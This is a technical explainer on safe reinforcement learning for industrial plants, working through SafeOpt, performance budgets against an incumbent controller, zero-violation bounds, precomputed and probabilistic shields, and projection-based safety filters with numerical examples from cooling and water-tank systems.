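$$S_n=\{a:\ l_n(z)-L\lVert z-a\rVert\ge 0\ \text{for some } z\in S_{n-1}\}$$

L is a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can change with the setting. A new setting is safe if the margin at some known safe setting is large enough to cover the largest possible drop between the two. The first set, S<sub>0</sub>, is the safe seed and must contain at least one setting. In a plant, the natural choice is the incumbent's setpoint.

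Suppose the incumbent runs at 7 °C, where the predicted margin is 1.1 °C with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1.0 °C. If engineers believe the margin falls by at most 0.8 °C per degree of warmer water, settings up to 1.0/0.8 = 1.25 degrees away are safe, so the upper edge of the safe set is 8.25 °C. Among the safe settings that could be the best or could enlarge the safe set if measured, SafeOpt tests the most uncertain. If it tests 8 °C and finds a margin of 0.6 °C with a lower bound of 0.5 °C, the safe set extends 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 degrees beyond 8 °C, to about 8.6 °C.

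Now suppose the fans reach full speed at 8 °C, and above that the margin falls by 2 °C per degree. The algorithm still certifies 8.5 °C, because 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, but the true margin there is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and the room overheats. With the correct L of 2, the first step could have gone no further than 7.5 °C, and testing 8.5 °C would have required more data. The steeper fall cannot be predicted from the data up to 8 °C, where the slope is only 0.5.

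The proof of the confidence bounds also assumes an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. According to *PACSBO* (2024), a limit set too high makes the search over-cautious, and one set too low may lead to unsafe tests. Fiedler and Menn (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, call this assumption a central obstacle to real use. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a limit.

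Fiedler and Menn's alternative uses a Lipschitz constant instead of the norm. An engineer can at least reason about this constant as degrees of room temperature per degree of water temperature, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that it is about as hard to estimate as the norm. The paper instead overestimates the norm from data and proves safety for the resulting algorithm. Both methods still need some assumption about what happens between and beyond the tested points.

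*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) observes that SafeOpt may also never reach the best setting if an unsafe region lies between that setting and the seed. For example, one chiller at full load and two at half load may both be safe, while some settings between them are not. A larger seed can help, but someone must first establish that it is safe. Weather also matters, since a setpoint that is safe in April may overheat a room in July. Designers can add the weather as an input, but the algorithm then has many more combinations to test.

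SafeOpt has a better record on hardware than most methods for safe exploration, mainly in robotics. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes drone controllers with a variant that accepts any setting whose lower confidence bound on performance is above a threshold, and *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) tests the approach in further experiments. The method suits a drone controller with a few gains, but it is much harder to apply to a chiller plant with a dozen interacting commands.

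### A running budget against the incumbent

A plant owner may care less about an absolute limit than about never doing much worse than before. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, turn this into a constraint. For every step h of every episode, they require

$$J_h^{\pi}\le(1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\pi^\dagger}+hb$$

J<sub>h</sub><sup>π</sup> is the learner's total cost up to step h, and J<sub>h</sub><sup>π†</sup> is what the incumbent π† would have incurred under the same conditions. The owner chooses the margins λ and b (this λ is unrelated to the Lagrangian weight). The constraint contains no expectation, so good days cannot offset a bad one. If the cost is energy, an owner might write this kind of performance floor into a contract.

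Suppose the cost is the number of degrees by which the warmest room exceeds 22 °C, and the incumbent would hold that room at 24 °C, a cost of 2 per step. With λ = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the allowance grows by 2.5 per step.

| Step | Incumbent's total | Allowance | Learner's cost | Learner's total | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.0 | 2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
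| 4 | 8 | 10.0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 2 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 15.0 | 2 | 14 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 14 | 17.5 | 2 | 16 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 20.0 | 2 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 18 | 22.5 | 4 | 22 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 25.0 | 2 | 24 | 1.0 |

The experiment in step 4 would have broken the constraint in any of the first three steps. The learner has to accumulate budget before it can use it, which is sensible on a first day. But the room reaches 26 °C in steps 4 and 9, so the learner would break a hard equipment limit of 25 °C twice while staying within budget. Unused budget also keeps accumulating, and after 100 quiet steps the learner could use 50 on a single experiment. A plant with hard limits needs a separate safeguard for them.

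The table also assumes that someone knows the incumbent's cost, which nobody does once the learner is in charge. Yang and colleagues get round this by limiting how far each action departs from the one the incumbent would take. They assume known Lipschitz constants for the cost and the plant's dynamics. They also assume that under the incumbent's control a disturbance has a bounded effect on later states. From these they compute a weight Γ, the most that a unit of departure can add to the cost from that step to the end of the episode. The learner may choose any action a that satisfies

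$$\Gamma_h\,\lVert a-\pi^\dagger(x_h)\rVert\le D_h$$

where x<sub>h</sub> is the current state and D<sub>h</sub> is the allowed deviation. If the policy proposes something further away, the algorithm substitutes the nearest permitted action. The allowance starts at b, if the lowest possible cost per step is zero. It then grows by at least b per step, less whatever the last departure used up. With b = 0.3 and a weight of 3 per degree, the first setpoint may differ from the incumbent's by 0.1 °C. If the learner copies the incumbent for nine steps, the tenth may differ by a full degree. Engineers who overestimate the constants keep the guarantee, but they get a larger Γ and even smaller experiments.

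When Yang and colleagues compare the learner with the best unconstrained policy, its regret has two parts. The first comes from not yet knowing the plant, and its daily average shrinks towards zero. The second comes from the constraint, which ties the controller to the incumbent, and this loss can recur every day however much data the controller collects. It is largest where the best policy differs most from the incumbent, which is also where there is most to gain. Setting λ or b loose enough removes this second loss, but it also removes most of the protection.

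Yang and colleagues use data-centre cooling as motivation, but they tested their method on scheduling computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions. Over 500 episodes, the method never broke the constraint, while ordinary RL and constrained RL both did.

### What zero violations cost

Every proof that a controller will cause zero violations has to assume some prior knowledge of the plant. Without it, the controller could not distinguish between two plants that have identical sensors but a valve wired backwards in one of them. Before any data arrived, it would have to treat both plants alike, so a command that cools one might overheat the other.

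The strongest kind is a safe action for every state. MASE relies on an emergency stop that can in effect freeze time. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call this restrictive in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. A cooling plant has no such stop, because servers keep producing heat after the chiller shuts down. A partial model of the plant can also be enough. Yu and colleagues cite an algorithm that uses such a model and achieves zero violations, but how fast it learns has not been proven.

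Most results assume that a safe policy is known at the start, and the incumbent controller can often fill this role. Its expected cost must be strictly below the limit, and the gap is called slack. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that the proofs generally also assume a bound on the violation in any one step. Both assumptions matter if the learner mixes old and new behaviour. Suppose the incumbent has a slack of 1 and an untried policy could exceed the limit by at most 9. Using the new policy on a random tenth of days keeps the expected cost within the limit, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. Without a bound, for example if the new policy could destroy a transformer, no share of days would be small enough to guarantee this.

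Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, present an algorithm that starts by running only a known safe policy. It continues until its cautious estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the true cost and the limit. After that, it estimates cost pessimistically and reward optimistically, and runs the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. With high probability, no policy it runs exceeds the limit on expected cost. If a safe policy is known to exist but has not been identified, Liu, Zhou and colleagues can prove that total violations stay bounded however long the algorithm runs, but not that they are zero.

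The price is slower learning. In the algorithm of Yu and colleagues, regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^{2.5}\,S\sqrt{AK}}{\bar C-\bar C_b}$$

for K episodes of H steps in a plant with S states and A actions, leaving out logarithmic factors. The denominator is the slack, the limit minus the safe policy's expected cost. Half the slack doubles the bound, so the learner may need four times as many days to reach the same average loss. An incumbent that already runs close to its limits is therefore a poor starting point. An owner could begin with a more cautious policy and accept higher energy use at first in exchange for faster learning.

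This drawback is partly unavoidable. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that any algorithm whose violations grow more slowly than the square root of time must have regret that depends on the slack. For tasks that never end, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a sufficient number of samples, which grows with the inverse square of the slack.

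Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that a learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best if that policy may exceed the limit by ε, and about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit at all. Here ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the limit. The first figure matches the lower bound for learning with no constraints, so the limit adds almost no episodes when small violations are allowed. Allowing no violations multiplies the number of episodes by about (H/ζ)².

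For a plant with 100 states, 10 actions and 24 hourly steps, and an ε of a tenth of the maximum return, the first formula gives 2.4 million days, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ζ = 2.4, the strict requirement raises this to 240 million. These figures assume the worst case, in which experience in one state gives no information about the others. Real plants are far more regular, so the formulas are useful for comparing conditions but not for planning a commissioning schedule. "Zero violation" here describes the policy at the end of learning. During learning, the analysis adds up violations in a way that lets good days cancel bad ones.

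Other recent results also differ on whether their guarantees cover the start of learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees zero violations only after an initial estimation phase, so the guarantee does not cover a plant's first days under the controller. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers the whole run, under a list of assumptions, by making each update small enough to use at most half of the safety margin that has been estimated with confidence. The chance of failure can add up over the updates, so a risk of one in 100,000 at each of 1,000 updates allows a total risk of up to 1%.

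Wendl and colleagues have tested a method with such a guarantee on a physical machine. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or offline data and trains a bolder one inside a learned model of the system. On the real system, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the cautious policy takes over after the next action. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, the bold action goes ahead if the forecast is 5, but the cautious policy takes control if it is 7. During training in the model, a run ends wherever this handover would occur, and the only reward counted from that point is what the cautious policy would collect. The bold policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely do better.

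They trained it on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres, making 60 decisions a second. Over five repetitions it ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and kept the measured cost within its limit throughout. This is good evidence that exploration with a safe starting policy can work outside a simulator. However, the proof assumes a well-calibrated model and a policy that is safe from the start, and the constraint again applies to the expected total cost. The car also started each run from a fresh state, whereas a building that overheats on Monday afternoon may still be warm on Tuesday. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem.

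There is less experience with infrastructure. Su and colleagues find real-world examples mainly in low-risk cases such as building energy management. In the Google and Trane cooling trials, the controller explored on working chillers within limits that the engineers wrote by hand.

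## Shields computed in advance from a model of the plant

A hand-written limit can stop only actions that break a rule immediately. A shield also stops actions that are harmless now but lead to a state where a violation is unavoidable. Before the controller starts, software searches a finite model of the plant for every state from which the controller can still keep it safe, and records the actions that lead only to such states. During operation, the shield looks up the current state in that record. It works equally well with an untrained policy and a good one, because the computation doesn't involve the policy.

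### How software computes a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard method, which needs a model and a safety rule. The model lists the plant's states, the available actions and every state that could follow each action. It contains no probabilities and can omit most of the plant's detail, but it must include every safety-relevant change the real plant can make.

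A safety rule is one whose violation always shows up within a finite time. "The tank must never overflow" qualifies, and so does a rule about timing, such as a minimum time between valve movements. Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic:

$$G\big((\text{closed}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)$$

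A valve that opens at the next step must stay open for the two steps after that. To apply this rule, the software adds the relevant history to each state, which here is the number of steps the valve must still hold its setting.

The software then treats operation as a game. The controller chooses an action, and an opponent chooses the worst next state the model permits. The calculation begins with W<sub>0</sub>, the set of all states that satisfy the rule, and repeatedly removes states the controller cannot defend:

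$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \mathrm{Next}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\ \text{for some action } a\}$$

Next(s,a) is the set of states that could follow action a in state s. Removing one state can leave others without a safe action, so the software repeats the removal step until no more states are removed. The remaining states form the winning region W, and the shield allows action a in state s only if all of Next(s,a) lies in W. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, so the shield always has a safe action available if the plant starts in W and behaves as the model permits.

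Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some plant consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the controller did afterwards. Any unnecessary restriction therefore comes from the model.

### A water tank worked through

A version of the hot-water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues illustrates the method. The tank holds 100 litres, and its level may be anywhere from 0 to 100. An open valve adds 1 or 2 litres per step, and users draw 0 or 1. Each new valve setting must hold for three steps. With levels in whole litres, two valve positions, and zero, one or two steps still to hold, the model has 101 × 2 × 3 = 606 states.

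The first round removes the states at 99 and 100 litres in which the valve must stay open, because the next step could overflow the tank. It also removes the states at 0 litres in which the valve must stay closed. The second round removes the states at 97 and 98 litres with two open steps to go and the state at 1 litre with two closed steps to go, because these could lead to a state removed in the first round. A third round removes no more states, so the winning region contains 597 of the 606 states.

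Opening the valve can add 2 litres in each of three steps, so the shield allows it only when the level is at most 100 − 6 = 94 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 1 litre in each of three steps, so the shield allows closing it only when the level is at least 3 litres.

| Action | Allowed level, worst inflow 2 litres | Allowed level, worst inflow 4 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Open a closed valve | 94 or less | 88 or less |
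| Keep an open valve open for one more step | 98 or less | 96 or less |
| Close an open valve | 3 or more | 3 or more |
| Keep a closed valve closed for one more step | 1 or more | 1 or more |

At 97 litres, opening the valve breaks no rule in that step, but the tank could overflow two steps later, before the valve is allowed to close again. The shield blocks the action while there is still an alternative. In the original example, the thresholds are 93 and 4 because the level must stay strictly inside the limits.

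The last column shows what happens if engineers are unsure of the valve and double the worst-case inflow to 4 litres. Opening the valve could then add 12 litres, so the upper threshold falls to 88. If the real inflow never exceeds 2, the controller can no longer open the valve when the tank holds between 89 and 94 litres, for no gain in safety. But if the inflow can reach 4 and the shield was computed for 2, opening the valve at 94 litres could raise the total to 106 in a 100-litre tank.

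The lower thresholds depend on the minimum inflow. An open valve adds at least 1 litre, which covers the largest draw. If the model also allowed an inflow of zero, the opponent could drain the tank whatever the valve did. The winning region would then be empty and no shield would exist. This is useful to discover before commissioning, because it means no controller could guarantee the rule under those assumptions.

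Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won by the shield once the plant does something the model rules out, so the shield then stops restricting actions. This is logically sound because the guarantee covers only plants that match the model. But a real installation should detect the mismatch and switch to a fallback controller, since otherwise an inflow the model rules out would remove every restriction.

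### Why the model must stay small

Each added component multiplies the number of states. Two such tanks controlled together have about 367,000 states, and three have about 223 million. Dividing each of the 24 constrained quantities in Luo and colleagues' cooling model into only ten levels would give 10<sup>24</sup> combinations.

Engineers can make the model smaller by including only what affects safety. The energy the tank's heater uses depends on the water level, and the RL controller may be learning that relationship, but the shield can ignore it. Engineers can also compute a separate, smaller shield for each part of a plant, provided that the parts don't affect each other's safety or that each model allows for the worst effect of neighbouring parts.

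A coarser model also helps but makes the shield stricter. If the tank model records the level only in bands of 10 litres, it has 60 states instead of 606. But 71 and 79 litres then fall in the same band, so in the model any step with the valve open could take the level into the next band, and three steps could take it across three. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at 70 litres or above and closing it below 30, compared with above 94 and below 3 in the finer model.

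Shields also work with a finite list of actions, so a continuous setpoint must be rounded to steps unless a safety filter handles it. They therefore suit decisions such as which pumps or chillers to run, where minimum running times resemble the tank's three-step rule.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, name modelling as one of the main barriers to using shields. Someone has to write the model in a specialised language and decide what to leave out. Their software, TempestPy, connects shield computation to standard RL tools. It also generates the models automatically for a family of grid-world games, but the owner of a waterworks would still have to pay someone to write one.

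### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. If the valve is closed at 96 litres, a pre-shield gives the policy a list containing only "stay closed". A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and, if it chooses "open", sends "stay closed" to the plant instead.

With a pre-shield, the plant always executes the action the policy chose, so it is clear which action produced a result. But the learning algorithm must handle a list of allowed actions that changes from step to step. In the scheme of Alshiekh and colleagues, the policy's inputs must also include the shield's state, such as how long the valve has been open.

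Post-shields work with almost any policy, including a frozen one, and the policy needs no information about the shield. The designer must choose what replaces a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues' basic version uses an arbitrary but fixed safe action, which is simple for operators to learn but may perform badly. The policy can instead rank its choices, for example "start chiller 3, start chiller 2, change nothing", and the shield sends the first safe one. Pranger and Könighofer also suggest using the least risky action or the safe action with the highest estimated value.

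When a shield replaces an unsafe action proposed by a policy that is still learning, training can either penalize the proposal or credit it with the reward that followed the replacement. If the proposal is credited, the policy may go on proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because they are never penalized. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even with a penalty, the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, even if the safety record during training was good.

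### Allowing a small risk

A shield that plans for the worst case treats a one-in-a-million pipe burst like an everyday event. If even the safest action carries some risk, the winning region may be empty. Probabilistic shields use a model that gives the probability of each next state, and compute

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\min}(s')$$

where V<sub>min</sub>(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, Pranger and Könighofer's version permits the least risky ones, so the plant keeps running but above the threshold.

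The threshold applies to each decision separately, and the risk figure assumes that the controller behaves as safely as possible from the next step onwards, which it may not do. If an hourly action has a 1% chance of overflowing the tank and otherwise returns it to a perfectly safe state, a threshold of 1% allows that action every hour. The chance of at least one overflow in a day is then 1 − 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or about 21%.

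In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of a shield failing to reduce risk. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are probabilistic models.) In a simulated power-management task, where a device serves requests until its battery runs out, the policy reached an unsafe state with probability 47.9%. The overall limit was 1%, but a shield with a per-step threshold blocked nothing, so the probability stayed at 47.9%.

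They also prove that no shield can in general enforce a limit on total risk without interfering with some policy that already respects it. For example, suppose hot and mild days are equally likely, and on any day the controller can try a bold setting that fails 2% of the time. The owner accepts a 1% daily risk of failure, averaged over hot and mild days. A policy that uses the bold setting only on hot days has a total risk of 1%, as does one that uses it only on mild days, but using it on both gives 2%.

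When the policy proposes a bold setting on a hot day, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on a mild one. If the shield allows bold settings on both kinds of day, it also allows the 2% policy. If it blocks them on either hot days or mild days, it interferes with an acceptable policy. The problem disappears only when the limit is zero, which is why ordinary shields don't have it.

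Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in every situation that did not occur. It guarantees that the limit is respected, but in tests it was as restrictive as an ordinary shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour in those situations, so it never blocks a policy that respects the limit, but in the weather example it would allow the 2% policy.

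The more useful compromise is to decide in advance when to take the risk, for instance by allowing riskier settings only on hot days. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then add recorded decisions one at a time. They keep an addition only if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless permission added early can use up some of the allowed risk, leaving too little for a better one later.

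The shield can also grow during operation, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could switch between a version that permits the bold setting only on hot days and one that permits it only on mild days, depending on the day. Each version would be safe on its own, but switching between them would permit the bold setting on both kinds of day and allow a risk of 2%.

In the power-management task with a 1% risk limit, the shield built from recorded decisions kept the risk at 1.0% and allowed 79.2% of the policy's actions. An ordinary shield kept the risk at zero and allowed 77.1%, so accepting the risk allowed few additional actions. In a drone-delivery task with the same limit, the share of allowed actions rose from 20.7% to 21.8% for a policy trained to ignore safety, and from 55.4% to 83.0% for one trained to be cautious. Accepting some risk may therefore help most when the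 starting policy is already fairly safe.

Even the slowest of these shields made more than 700 decisions per second, which is fast enough for slow plants. The proofs' assumption that the model's probabilities are exactly right from the first day is harder to meet, because few plant owners could supply such probabilities.

### When the probabilities are unknown

A robust shield replaces each unknown probability with a range and guards against the worst value in it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) adds a risk budget, so that the guarantee covers the total risk. After each action, the shield assigns a budget to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget.

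Suppose the current risk budget is 5%, and an action leads to either a calm state or a tense one. The lowest achievable risk is 0% in the calm state and 20% in the tense one. If the tense state is known to follow 10% of the time, it uses 0.1 × 20% = 2 percentage points of the budget, which leaves 3 for the calm state. Since the calm state follows 90% of the time, it can have a budget of 3% / 0.9 ≈ 3.3%.

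Suppose the 10% is an estimate from 20 trials, two of which ended in the tense state. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. At 32%, the tense state would need 6.3% of risk, more than the whole budget, so the shield blocks the action. If 10 of 100 trials end in the tense state, the upper end falls to about 18%, and the shield allows the action with a budget of 1.8% in the calm state. In a full model, all the ranges must be correct at once, so each must be wider than these.

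The shield therefore needs data before the first day. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, and required 95% confidence in the model as a whole. The 606-state tank has 808 combinations, since the controller has a choice in only a third of the states. Collecting a thousand samples of each, at one sample every five minutes, would take nearly eight years. Some samples would also require opening the valve when the tank is almost full.

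For these reasons, the samples usually have to come from a simulator, as they did in the experiments. The 95% confidence then applies to the simulator's probabilities, and the guarantee does not cover differences between the simulator and the plant. The method also needs either a complete list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for each, because sampling alone cannot prove that an event never happens.

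Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with coloured bombs and a Pacman game. Their shields met the required safety probability, while shields that treated the estimates as exact often fell short when samples were few. In one Pacman version, too few samples left the ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet that requirement. The safety results are satisfaction rates from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few episodes to check a risk of 1% or less.

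### Learning the model during operation

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that needs no samples at the start. It assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The shield starts with a wide range for each probability and recomputes the ranges as the controller gathers data. By default, it allows an action if the controller can keep the risk over the next 100 steps to 5% or less, even in the worst case. If no action meets that limit, the shield allows actions that are close to the safest one available.

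At first nearly every action appears unsafe, so the shield relies on this fallback rule and lacks the data to rank actions well. Its first update comes after 1,000 episodes, which would be almost three years if each episode were one day of plant operation. More frequent updates are possible, but none of the intervals Brorholt and colleagues tried was best in every environment.

The default version also lets a random action bypass the shield on 5% of steps. In a plant with 288 decisions a day, about 14 would be unshielded. The bypass is there because the shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried, so it may block safe actions indefinitely. With random actions restricted to those the shield allowed, the controller missed better routes in two of five environments. A plant owner would probably have to accept that loss, since random unshielded actions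 would defeat the shield's purpose on the first day.

Brorholt and colleagues trained each version 100 times and calculated how likely the final policy was to cause an unsafe episode. The table gives the averages for different look-ahead distances.

| Simulated environment | 6 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 8.2% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Ant passing a predator | 3.1% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
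| Ground with sinkholes | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Choice between a safe and a risky road | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 47.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

The aircraft policy exceeded 5% at every distance, and the shield mostly used its fallback rule there. Look-ahead made the most difference where danger developed slowly. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the controller took the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. The shield was very effective near the gravity well, where unshielded training gave a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. But extending the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps cut the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2. Buildings also respond slowly, so a short look-ahead could miss overheating that takes hours to develop.

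During training, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations in most environments as a shield computed from the true probabilities. This is a good result for a method that starts without data, but it doesn't make the violations acceptable in a plant. The first update also caused a temporary drop in reward in three environments, because it abruptly changed the set of allowed actions. Operators would notice such a change too, just when they had become used to the old behaviour.

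### When a safe plant cannot do its job

A shield can satisfy every safety rule while making the plant's task impossible. Suppose the tank must occasionally reach 99 litres for disinfection. If the shield assumes a worst inflow of 2 litres, it lets the valve stay open up to 98 litres, so the tank can reach 99. If it assumes a worst inflow of 4 litres, it closes the valve above 96. The tank then can't reach 99 if the real inflow is never more than 2 litres, because the level can't rise above 98.

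Requirements of this kind, that something desirable must eventually happen, are called liveness properties. A shield can account for them by keeping the system out of states from which the task can no longer be completed. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues compute shields this way in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using rules written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that keeps the computation manageable. The shield keeps the task possible, such as filling the tank to 99 litres, but does not make the policy carry it out.

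Their main example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because of the explosion risk. The first model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the original shield has no defined response.

The system monitors the plant for events that contradict the model. When it detects one, it pauses the controller, weakens the false assumption and, if the rules still conflict, weakens a rule as well. In the mine, it changes the pumping rule so that it applies only when there is no methane. The water must also go down eventually, which is impossible if methane never clears, so engineers have to add the assumption that methane keeps clearing for at least two steps at a time. Once this assumption is written down, someone can check whether the mine's ventilation makes it true.

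Georgescu and colleagues trained each policy under the original assumption, then tested it in simulation with methane and high water occurring together. Measured against the repaired rules, a fixed shield that enforced both rules had a success rate of 100% in training and zero in the test. The adaptive shield achieved 100% in both. It replaced 19% of the policy's actions, compared with 40% for the fixed shield, with a similar reward. Constrained policy optimisation, the small-step method of Achiam and colleagues, also satisfied the rules in training, but its success rate in the test was only 1%.

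A second test used the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine has to collect divers without running out of oxygen. When oxygen fell twice as fast as the model assumed, the fixed shield failed because it let the submarine stay down too long. The adaptive shield still enforced the oxygen rule but dropped the requirement to reach some of the deeper divers.

A real plant using this approach would need a fallback controller to run the equipment during the pause. The owner might also want to approve changes to the rules, since the repaired mine-pump rule lets water stay high for as long as methane is present. That is a sensible priority in a mine with a high explosion risk, but another site might need to evacuate people or start emergency ventilation, and the pump's model includes neither action.

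## Filters that correct continuous actions

Shields choose from a finite list of actions, but a fan speed or valve position can take any value in a range. A safety filter handles such actions directly, replacing an unsafe proposal with the closest action that it predicts to be safe. For a proposal a in state s, the filter solves

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\lVert\hat a-a\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{no predicted violation after taking }\hat a\text{ in }s$$

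Mathematicians call this correction a projection, because it moves a point outside a set to the nearest point inside. The filter calculates the projection during operation, so it needs a fast model and a rule for which actions are safe. The simplest rule uses a prediction one step ahead.

### One step ahead with a linear model

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, wanted an RL controller to respect its limits from the first moment of training, with data-centre cooling as one of their motivating cases. For each limited quantity c<sub>i</sub>, such as a temperature, they train a small neural network to predict how strongly the action affects it:

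$$c_i(s_{t+1})\approx c_i(s_t)+g_i(s_t)^{\top}a_t$$

The network's output g<sub>i</sub> lists the effect of one unit of each action in the current state. Because the prediction is a straight line in the action, the nearest safe action has a simple formula when only one limit matters. If C<sub>i</sub> is the limit, then

$$\lambda_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c_i(s)+g_i^{\top}a-C_i}{g_i^{\top}g_i}\right),\qquad \tilde a=a-\lambda_{j}\,g_{j}$$

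where j is the limit with the largest λ. The top of the fraction is the predicted excess over the limit. If there is none, λ is zero and the proposal goes through unchanged.

Suppose a server aisle is at 26.5 °C, its limit is 27 °C, and the policy proposes cutting fan speed by 20 percentage points. According to the model, each point cut adds 0.04 °C over the next five minutes, so the aisle would reach 27.3 °C. The excess is 0.3 °C, which gives λ = 0.3/0.04² = 187.5 and a correction of 187.5 × 0.04 = 7.5 points. The filter therefore allows a cut of 12.5 points, which should take the aisle to 27 °C.

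If each point actually adds 0.06 °C, the aisle reaches 27.25 °C and exceeds the limit. A projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the model's safe range, so any underestimate of the effect becomes a violation. Engineers who know that the effect is at most 0.06 °C can use that figure instead, which lowers the allowed cut to 8.3 points. If the true effect is 0.04 °C, the aisle then stops at 26.8 °C and the cut is a third smaller than it could safely have been.

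With several actuators, the formula divides the correction in proportion to their effects. Say the policy also proposes closing a water valve by 10 points, at 0.03 °C per point. The filter then cuts fan speed by 10.4 points and closes the valve by 2.8. This division depends on the units. If the software records the valve position from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, nearly all the correction falls on the valve, and the filter opens it by about 10 points instead of closing it. Someone has to choose the scales deliberately, because they determine which action counts as "nearest".

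The formula can also fail when a proposal would break two limits. Suppose a second aisle shares the fans, warms by 0.08 °C per point and has 0.8 °C to spare, so the largest safe cut is 10 points. λ is 187.5 for the first aisle and 125 for the second. The filter corrects only for the limit with the larger λ, so it allows a cut of 12.5 points and the second aisle ends 0.2 °C over its limit. Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one limit is active at the solution, which is true here, but the formula still selects the wrong limit. A general solver for quadratic programs avoids the problem, and its extra computing time hardly matters on a plant that acts every five minutes.

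Another weakness is that the model predicts no change when the action is zero. If the action is a change in fan speed and the servers are getting busier, the aisle can warm even if the fan speed stays the same. A plant model would need an extra term to account for this warming.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. They first trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. The layer started correcting actions a little before the walls, to allow for inertia. In ten training runs per task, the controller with the layer never broke a limit, while controllers that only received a penalty for approaching a wall broke limits at every setting tried.

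When each episode of training data held one random action throughout, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Operating logs from a plant with a steady existing controller resemble such data, so a low prediction error on those logs is weak evidence that the filter will work.

Sometimes no available action satisfies the constraint. If the aisle is already at 27.5 °C, the formula requires 12.5 more points of fan speed, but the fans may have only 10 left. Dalal and colleagues rely on a conservative backup controller to take over when a plant nears its operating limits, and suggest that their filter is useful in practice partly because it makes these takeovers rarer.

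### Control barrier functions

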